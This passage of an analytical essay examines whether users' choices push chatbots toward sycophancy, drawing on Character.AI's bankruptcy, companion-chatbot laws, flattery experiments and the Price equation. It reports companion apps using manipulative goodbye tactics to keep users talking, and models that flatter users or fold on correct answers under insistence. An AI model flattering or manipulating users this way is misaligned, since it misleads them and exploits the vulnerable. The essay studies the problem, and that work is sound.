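Users' resentment might restrain developers, but only where users notice what the app is doing. People clearly wanted to quit an app whose character grabbed them or begged. Promising one more thing kept people talking longest and made them no more likely to want to quit. If users abandoned apps only over tactics that bothered them, competition would lead developers to drop the crude tactics but keep the most effective one. Similarly, when raters penalize gushing praise, the chatbot can still end up flattering people tactfully.

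Participants were paid to talk once with a companion they hadn't used before, and nobody followed them afterwards. The hook may stop working after repeated use, and pleading may work better on someone who has grown attached to a character. People's stated wish to leave a fictional app also only roughly predicts whether they would delete a real one.

### Character.AI's rise and bankruptcy

Character.AI grew faster than Chai. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas of the goodbye studies), founded it in November 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. In 2024 both founders and dozens of employees returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

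Weeks later, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with the app's characters. Other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's product-liability claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI announced in October that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It settled several lawsuits in January 2026, so no trial established whether the app had caused the deaths.

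On October 12, 2026, Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganization. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The court filings put more weight on costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company said its business was unsustainable even without them.

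The published figures support that account. *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Revenue in August was $5.3 million, less than the average monthly computing bill of $7 million. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its total monthly costs must have been roughly $13 million to $14 million. Computing and salaries leave $4 million to $5 million of that unexplained. Legal fees are part of this remainder, so they can account for at most about half of the monthly loss.

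Longer conversations can make a companion app's finances worse. Beauchamp estimated that a typical Chai user sends about 150 messages in a 90-minute session, perhaps 30 times as many as someone who asks an assistant a few questions. Every reply adds to computing costs, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) stresses, but extra time brings in money only if the user subscribes, buys something or sees advertisements. Landymore describes Character.AI as highly engaging but says its owner failed to earn enough from the time people spent on it. That isn't evidence that training for engagement caused the bankruptcy, and Chai's experiments can't show how Character.AI trained its models.

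Character.AI changed the models its users talked to because it was short of money, regardless of what users preferred. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Colin Adams, as saying that the company moved to cheaper hardware and adapted open models "rather than developing proprietary foundation models". Computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $7 million in 2026. Landymore calls the cheaper models "lobotomized", a word he takes from the news site 404 Media.

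Character.AI's app may continue under a new owner after the company's bankruptcy. On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of the app, its brand and its models. The bid was worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney, which had earlier demanded that the app stop using its characters, won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court planned to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

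The buyer intends to keep the app running and preserve users' characters and chat histories. Without an acceptable bid, the company would have shut the platform down. Users had made the app worth buying, but its survival depended on an investor's offer and a court's approval.

### What lawsuits and companion laws changed

A single lawsuit can make a harm very expensive for a company even when that harm barely shows up in engagement data. An A/B test with 10,000 people in each group will almost never include a harm that strikes one user in a million, and retention figures count a user who died the same way as one who stopped coming back. For Character.AI, the most visible result of lawsuits was the loss of a large group of customers. State attorneys general say that minors hold 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking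 to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale because of the children's private conversations. Under terms the company announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

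California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

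Neither law forbids training a chatbot to keep people talking, so a character could still answer a goodbye by promising one more thing. An early draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. If Beauchamp's figure of 90 minutes for a typical session is right, most sessions end well before the three-hour mark, when the app has to repeat that it is a machine.

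Apple's rules may affect more products than either state's law, because an app that Apple rejects loses access to iPhone users everywhere. According to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026), companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interaction will need an 18+ rating by January 12, 2027. An app that relies on teenagers to grow would have to drop those features or find older users.

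Lawsuits, laws and store rules make it harder to run a romantic companion app for teenagers, but there is little evidence yet that the state laws have forced any product off the market. New York's law had been in force for eleven months when Character.AI went bankrupt. In a court application quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company listed "regulatory engagement" among its problems, after high costs and possible legal liabilities. The published accounts do not separate the cost of complying with companion laws from the cost of investigations and lawsuits.

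Older consumer law might cover the tactics companion apps use to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues argue that these tactics fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, designs that subvert or impair a consumer's ability to choose. They add that the European Union's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques. The most effective tactic in their experiments is an ordinary polite sentence, so a regulator who accepted the argument would still have to decide where friendliness ends and manipulation begins.

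## Do people prefer the more flattering chatbot, and do they come back to it?

Users can select for flattery only if enough of them favor it. OpenAI employees said that people came back more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o, but that version differed from the other candidates in more than its flattery. In an experiment, researchers can change only the flattery. The results so far seem to conflict, largely because the experiments compare flattery with different things.

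### Flattery against criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the poster did behave badly. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

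People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. That 13% is a rise in the average answer on a seven-point scale, roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points, not a 13% increase in visits. They preferred the flattering replies whether the wording sounded warm or machine-like, and whether they believed a person or an AI had written it.

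Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so some may have mistaken agreement for good judgment. The flattering chatbot also made them more certain they had been right and less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to be critical of the user but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer something like today's chatbots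 to a much more disapproving one, but not whether they would like even more flattery.

In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and talked briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

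People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The neutral chatbot may have seemed unusually cold, because the researchers stripped validating language from its replies in a second pass. Even so, the result is harder to dismiss as a dislike of criticism, since participants could avoid criticism without choosing flattery.

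Developers might not discover this preference by asking people what they want. In another of the five studies, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support would matter in a conversation about a personal problem. Emotional support and recognition of their strengths mattered much more to them from someone close than from an AI, while practical advice mattered about equally from both. In a third study, with 391 people, the flattering chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and recognition, but no better on practical advice. Most people in the choice study still picked the flattering chatbot.

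### More flattery than usual

The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty that included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a stock fund and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some tasks they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to imitate ChatGPT. For others they talked with a version that was also told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning", and for the rest they used no chatbot.

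The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. (The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models that the economists tested.)

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that this choice would be carried out for a randomly selected 1% of them. The researchers also varied the underlying model, so the effect of flattery can be compared with the effect of changing models.

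| Outcome | Average | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The drops in usefulness and enjoyment are small but statistically significant. The drop in people choosing the same chatbot again is less certain, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 and a margin of error from about three points fewer to no change. So extra flattery is unlikely to increase repeat use by much, at least for tasks like these, though the experiment doesn't prove that it drives people away. A developer seeking repeat use would have done much better by offering the newer model.

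Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. This would mean that people don't want more flattery than they already get, not that they dislike it.

Participants may also have marked the more flattering version down because it was less informative. It mentioned fewer objective facts and was less likely to give the right answer on tasks that had one. The ordinary chatbot, despite its slant, moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, while the more flattering version had no clear effect on their decisions. If people marked it down for being less informative, a developer who made a chatbot more flattering without leaving anything out might avoid the lower ratings.

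### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Flattering version | Alternative | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | Takes the user's side | Disapproves politely | Personal conflicts | Stated likelihood of returning 13% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 500 | Affirms the user's views | One neutral, one challenging | Personal situations | 54.6% chose the flattering version |
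| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | More sycophantic than commercial chatbots | Imitates ChatGPT | Thirty decision tasks | 1.5 points fewer wanted it again |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the flattering chatbot with. In the live chat that Cheng and colleagues ran, the flattering version was close to what people already use, and the alternative was much harsher. Conlon and Schwardmann compared something like an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering version of it. People could prefer today's level of flattery to both the harsher and the more flattering versions, in which case both results would be right.

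People's preference for flattery probably also depends on the subject. Someone who hears that they were right in a quarrel gets immediate relief and has no answer key to check the verdict against, whereas in many of the economists' tasks, bad advice could cost participants a bonus. Participants were also keener to consult a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones. Chatbot Arena votes suggest a similar difference, since visitors favored agreement most strongly when they had made an invalid moral claim. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may affect decisions more in areas closer to people's identity, such as politics.

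The studies also differ in whether a participant's preference had consequences. Saying that you would return to a chatbot has none. In the economists' study, the participant's choice had real consequences, but only a small chance of affecting one short conversation. Neither method measures whether people return to an app in everyday use, and the companies that hold records of this seldom publish them.

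Averages also hide large differences between users. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating. One wanted to scream at the compliments that opened every answer, and another called the chatbot a "yes man" after it approved weak business ideas the user had submitted as a test. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the sample can't show how common either attitude is among users in general. Even if users slightly dislike extra flattery on average, a minority could still want much more of it.

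### Flattery or good manners?

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, September 2026) argues that people may have good reason to like some of what researchers count as sycophancy. Psychologists use "receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to consider another person's view, even when disagreeing with it. For example, a receptive critic might say they can see why someone likes a poem before explaining what is wrong with it.

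The researchers scored replies on four common signs of social sycophancy: validation, indirect wording, acceptance of the user's framing and a positive tone. All the replies told a Reddit poster that they were in the wrong. Replies with higher sycophancy scores were also more receptive (correlation 0.64). When the researchers had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive, about 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply. A reply can therefore score as more sycophantic on these measures while criticizing the user just as firmly.

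In an experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that gave the same verdict. They rated rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to take their own problems to the author. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong showed this preference just as clearly.

For replies written by a chatbot, the gain was only 0.13 points. Chatbots' original replies were already much more receptive than people's, and the more receptive an original was, the less a rewrite improved it. This suggests that developers have already achieved most of the gain available from making chatbots more receptive.

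The argument means that a rise in a sycophancy score, or a preference for replies that score highly, may have an innocent explanation. To rule that out, researchers have to check whether the substance of the answer changes to suit the user. The argument doesn't account for what Cheng and colleagues found, because their two chatbots gave different verdicts.

Isley and colleagues presented models with the same conflict in the user's own words and as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means a model is equally hard on the user in both versions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54, so the models' verdicts had shifted toward the user along with their manner.

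When the models instead wrote an answer first and then revised only how they expressed it, they became much more receptive and the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. A developer who aims only for a more agreeable manner may also get deference, much as training for warmth increased sycophancy. But developers don't have to supply deference to give users the tact they like.

### What changes over weeks

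Flattery that pleases people in one conversation might become tiresome over many. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The flattering chatbot kept its appeal over the three weeks. Its users consistently found it more helpful than the neutral chatbot's users found theirs, and felt better after using it. They also increasingly felt that it understood them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The neutral group preferred friends and family by 0.37 points more than the flattering chatbot's users did, on a seven-point scale.

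The people with the flattering chatbot also became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70 in the neutral group), though they did not spend less time with others. In an earlier single-session study of 592 people, those who had just talked with a flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to get a friend or relative to understand them. A chatbot could therefore gain users by making conversations with friends and relatives seem harder, even if the chatbot itself did not improve.

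The researchers paid people to come back, so these results don't show that they would have returned without payment. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, but the bonus for finishing may have hidden a difference.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), followed people for longer and tested five levels of a related trait called relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, reveals things about itself and shows an interest in the user's life. The researchers varied the trait by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a Llama model's internal activity, or subtracting it. Adding more made the model act more like a friend, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British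 adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The trial separated what psychologists call "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the distant ones on scales from 0 to 100.

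| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
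| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Final rating, adjusted for the rating before the trial |

The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their advantage because people tired of them and warmed to the distant ones. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the advantage would have disappeared after about twelve more conversations. Meanwhile, signs of attachment increased. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

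The evidence that participants wanted the chatbot is weaker than the evidence that their pleasure in it faded. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. To test behavior, the researchers let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, but the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes on average than the distant ones.

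People's feeling that the chatbot understood them grew in the first trial but declined in the second. However, flattery and relationship-seeking are different traits, and some participants in the second trial discussed government policy instead of their personal lives. Jokes and claims of shared experience lose their appeal over time, but it is too early to assume that flattery does too.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking chatbots. Measuring return visits instead would not solve this, because people can keep wanting to use a chatbot after they have stopped liking it.

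### A preference with a peak

People in the British trial liked a moderate amount of relationship-seeking best. They found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future when the researchers added half of the full dose. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the full dose, so users might still have preferred more of the trait, but not the full dose.

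Biologists distinguish directional selection, in which more of a trait is always better, from stabilizing selection, in which an intermediate amount does best. Birth weight is the textbook example of the second, because very small and very large babies have historically been less likely to survive. To see how this could work for chatbots, suppose that users' liking for a chatbot, out of 100, is

100 − 4 × (flattery − 5)²,

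where flattery runs from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Flattery | Liking | Gain from one more step of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | +12 |
| 4 | 96 | +4 |
| 5 | 100 | −4 |
| 6 | 96 | −12 |
| 7 | 84 | −20 |

Suppose users like a chatbot most when its flattery is at level 5. A developer at 3 then has a strong reason to add flattery, and one at 7 has an equally strong reason to remove it. If two rivals compete only for users' liking, both end up near 5. Competition gets them there faster but gives neither a reason to go past 5. The reaction to OpenAI's models fits this pattern, since users complained about gushing praise in April 2025 and about coldness in August.

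The evidence for a peak in preference is better for relationship-seeking than for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compared only two levels of flattery, and an almost flat response could also mean people didn't care much either way. The most flattering of the three chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues offered was the most popular, so any peak for personal advice may lie at that level or beyond it. Researchers would need to test several levels of flattery on the same personal problems to find it.

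A peak in user preference also limits how flattering chatbots become, but the preferred level can still be harmful. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, the flattering chatbot was only about as affirming as commercial products, yet it made people less willing to repair a relationship. If users like that level of flattery best, their choices will help keep chatbots at that level.

The level of friendliness people like most may also change with use. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were more interested in AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If using a friendlier chatbot makes people want a still friendlier one, developers could keep making chatbots friendlier without exceeding what users want. But the appeal of relationship-seeking also fades, which would work against this, and a four-week trial is too short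 to show which effect is stronger.

A developer who rewards something other than liking may push a chatbot's behavior past the point users like most. For example, rewarding longer conversations would favor the promise of "one more thing" that companion apps make, even if it didn't make users enjoy the chatbot more.

Personalization could weaken the limit further. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that can tell users apart could give constant affirmation only to those who crave it. Users who would have complained, such as programmers who find it irritating, would not see it.

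## Have chatbots changed as a group, and did users' choices between them cause it?

Chatbots as a group have shown no trend toward more sycophancy since 2024, and newer models give in to insistent users less often than older ones. The group average alone doesn't show how users' choices affected it, because users may have been moving toward the more flattering products while developers made each product less flattering. A formula from evolutionary biology can separate the two effects, but no published study appears to have used it to measure how users' choices changed a behavioral trait of chatbots.

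### Splitting the change in two

Suppose two chatbots each have half of all use, and they score 0.60 and 0.40 on a sycophancy scale. The average, weighted by use, is 0.50. A year later the first has 60% of use and the second 40%, and their developers have replaced both models with successors that score 0.50 and 0.35. The weighted average is now 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.44.

If the shares change but the old models stay the same, the average becomes 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52, so users' choices raise it by 0.02. Replacing the old models with their successors at the new shares then lowers the average by 0.08. The first developer's redesign contributes 0.6 × (−0.10) = −0.06 and the second's contributes 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.02. Users moved toward the more sycophantic chatbot, but the average still fell by 0.06 overall because both developers made their models less sycophantic.

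This is an application of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970:

change in the average = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is a chatbot's score, w is its new share divided by its old one (1.2 and 0.8 in the example), and Δz is the successor's score minus the predecessor's. The covariance and the average, E, both use the old shares as weights. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, calls the first part selection and the second transmission. The covariance is the same as in reward training, except that growth in use replaces reward. Because the second part includes w, a developer who overhauls a chatbot that almost nobody uses barely changes the average.

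The two parts always add up to the total because the equation is only arithmetic, so it can't show why people moved. If they preferred the first chatbot because it wrote better code, the selection part would still be +0.02.

*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the data the calculation requires: an earlier population, a later one, the trait value of every member of both, and a link from each later member to its predecessor. For chatbots, the calculation also requires each model's usage share. These requirements can be met outside biology. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), for example, applies the equation to the rules of online communities.

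A new chatbot has no predecessor, so it fits neither part. If a third chatbot with a score of 0.30 took a tenth of all use, drawn from the other two in proportion to their shares, the average would fall from 0.44 to 0.426. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) credits Kerr and Godfrey-Smith with an extended version of the equation that adds immigration as a separate source of change.

### Choices inside the firm

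Users also influence which candidate a developer releases, as they did when OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4o. Because this happens before release, the basic equation counts it as transmission. With records of the candidates, one can split the transmission part again. Suppose the first developer's candidates averaged 0.46, and it released the one users liked best in an A/B test, a candidate that scored 0.50. The second developer's candidates averaged 0.33, and it released one that scored 0.35.

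| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Users move between chatbots | 0.1 × 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.40 | +0.020 |
| Developers release candidates that users prefer | 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.02 | +0.032 |
| The average candidate differs from the old model | 0.6 × (−0.14) + 0.4 × (−0.07) | −0.112 |
| Total | | −0.060 |

In this example, users' preferences added 0.052, but someone who had only market shares and the scores of released models would miss most of that effect. Developers seldom publish the scores of candidates they reject. The −0.112 also partly reflects users' influence, since it includes the effects of training on their ratings.

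The answer also depends on what counts as one chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, a great deal of use moved to the new model without most users choosing it. This looks like a huge amount of selection if each model version counts separately, but it is transmission, a change within one chatbot, if ChatGPT counts as a single continuing product. Counting by product suits the question of whether users' choices between products matter.

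### Newer models under test

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, using two messages with opposite leanings for each of their thirty decision tasks. An AI grader measured sycophancy as in their experiment, by the share of considerations that supported the user's leaning. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The earliest few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the supporting share has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.766). The economists found no significant trend in flattery or agreement either.

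That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points a year in each direction, so sycophancy could have been rising by about a point a year, though a surge is much less likely. For comparison, the instruction that made the experimental chatbot more sycophantic raised its supporting share by 15 points. The measure may also understate differences between models, because the grader found no considerations on either side in 27% of cases and the economists counted those replies as evenly balanced.

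A flat trend fits the economists' suggestion that chatbots are already near users' bliss point, but it could also result from users and developers pushing chatbots in opposite directions. The trend also weights all 102 models equally, so a model that hardly anyone uses affects it as much as the one behind ChatGPT.

The clearest sign of change comes from *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 60 models from 13 developers in scenes where a user sends four increasingly insistent messages, whatever the model replies. In one scene, a user who claims to teach math insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, a user who wasn't sick wants a doctor's note for a sick day. In a third, someone about to quit work and become a day trader asks the model to believe in them. Six AI coders judged whether the model "folded", meaning it gave up the position Parikh thought it should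 keep.

Models folded in 22% of these conversations, and newer ones folded less. The rank correlation between a model's fold rate and its release date was −0.67. Parikh then wrote six more scenes and registered predictions for them in advance. These scenes were harder, and models folded in 34% of them, but more capable models again folded less (−0.69). Capability and release date are very closely correlated, so the study can't show which of them matters.

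The pattern also held when Parikh compared models only with others from the same developer. The correlation between capability and folding was −0.58 in the first set of scenes and −0.83 in the second. Because a developer's more capable models are usually its later ones, this is evidence that successors folded less than their predecessors, which would make the transmission part negative. These are rank correlations, so they show the direction of the change but not its size.

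How much of this is an improvement depends partly on the scenes. In one, a nursing student plans to drop out in the last semester to run an Etsy shop and asks the model to "just be happy for me". All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded both times in this scene, and seven of them folded in no other scene. In the conversation that Parikh prints, the model gives two clear warnings and then apologizes for them, which many people would consider kind. In the scene about the doctor's note, 94% of the folds came in the first reply, before the user had applied much pressure, so that scene mainly measures willingness to help with a deception. Each model went through each scene only twice.

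A model can keep its answer under pressure because it weighs evidence well or because it rarely revises its answers for any reason. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by an outside source described as reliable. The two rates are positively correlated across models, so models that look less sycophantic also tend to revise their answers less often when given a good reason. Parikh's users plead and insist but offer no good evidence, so a model that rarely revises its answers would do well in those scenes.

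Progress within one company may also be uneven. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models on a scale where 5 is the most sycophantic. Without protective instructions, the average rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. It then fell, and across all test conditions the best generation 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Comparing only the first two generations would have suggested that Google's models were becoming more sycophantic. The study is weak evidence by itself, because the main AI judge was one of the models under test and three of the five people who checked its scores were Keough's relatives.

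### The model and the product

Conlon and Schwardmann and Parikh reached the models through APIs and supplied their own system prompts. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, memory and other features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots both ways. They used 1,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and another 1,000 conflicts, each told from both sides. They measured validation, indirect wording, acceptance of the user's framing, and moral sycophancy, which meant telling both sides of a conflict that they had done nothing wrong.

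Averaged over these measures, sycophancy was 10 to 18 points more common on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini than through their APIs. For DeepSeek, it was 8 points less common on the website, mainly because the chatbot took both sides of a conflict in 43% of cases there, compared with 82% through the API. Some of the measures count ordinary tact as sycophancy, so a higher rate isn't always worse. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the websites caused the differences.

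The gap between API and website scores matters when judging the effect of users' choices because it changes how the products rank. Of the four, Claude was the least sycophantic through the API but the second most sycophantic on the websites. If people moved from Gemini to Claude, the average user would appear to meet slightly less sycophancy according to the API scores, but more according to the website scores.

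The gap could also hide a trend, because API tests would miss any warmth companies have been adding through system prompts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant. The study describes the products at one time, and there is no comparable record of how the gap has changed.

### What successors inherit

Users' moves between companies have lasting effects only if the companies' models stay different, as Lewontin's condition of heredity requires. Parikh found lasting differences in the models' manner. Anthropic's models tend to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and suggest an alternative. OpenAI's warn and name feelings less, and almost never mention their own rules. Google's are the most likely to cite their rules or the fact that they are an AI, and Meta's are the most likely to write the document they should have refused. Six of 17 such ways of responding differed between companies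 by more than chance would explain, and four of those six did so again in the second set of scenes.

A model's company was a less reliable guide to whether it would fold than to its manner. Differences in fold rates between companies were not statistically significant in the first set of scenes, and those in the second came largely from the nursing student. Someone who switches companies is therefore more likely to get a different manner than a firmer chatbot. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's style passes from model to model through weights, training data or written guidelines.

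A model's ancestry is easier to trace on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and adapt. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models there. Many of the records list the model a developer started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. They treated each model's metadata, such as its license, languages and task, as roughly like DNA and measured how much any two models had in common.

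Related models were much more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent. If fine-tuning changed models at random, each sibling would differ from the parent by one set of changes and from the other sibling by two. Fine-tuned models must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

| Trait | Direction of change from parent to child | How common or how large |
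|---|---|---|
| License | From restrictive company licenses toward open ones | 15% of children have a different license |
| Languages | From many languages toward a few, mainly English | Sharp fall in the number listed |
| Documentation | Shorter and more often automatic | About half the parent's length |
| Task | From basic text processing toward generation, then classification | 23% of children have a different task |

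The change in licenses is surprising because some of it may violate the original licenses. Google's license for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement, yet developers who change the license most often switch to one of two that have no such condition. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal trouble, and that demand for English-language products explains the change in languages.

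In the Price equation, these changes all count as transmission, because they happen when a developer makes a new model from an old one. They would occur even if every model were equally popular. Outside pressure may still have caused them, but so may convenience. For example, fine-tuning software probably generates much of the automatic documentation. The study covers models' labels, not their behavior, so it can't show whether a flattering model tends to have flattering descendants.

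### Who uses which model

The most detailed public record of usage shares comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenRouter, and the rest work for the investment firm a16z. They had no access to the text of the conversations, so they could not score the models' behavior.

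Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, assembled weekly shares for 358 model versions from 41 developers, from February 2024 to October 2026. They found that a leading model typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. In their main calculation, newer models from rival companies account for 84% of the usage share that such a model loses in its first year, and newer models from its own developer account for 14%. If the models that gain share also differ in sycophancy from those that lose it, the selection part could be large.

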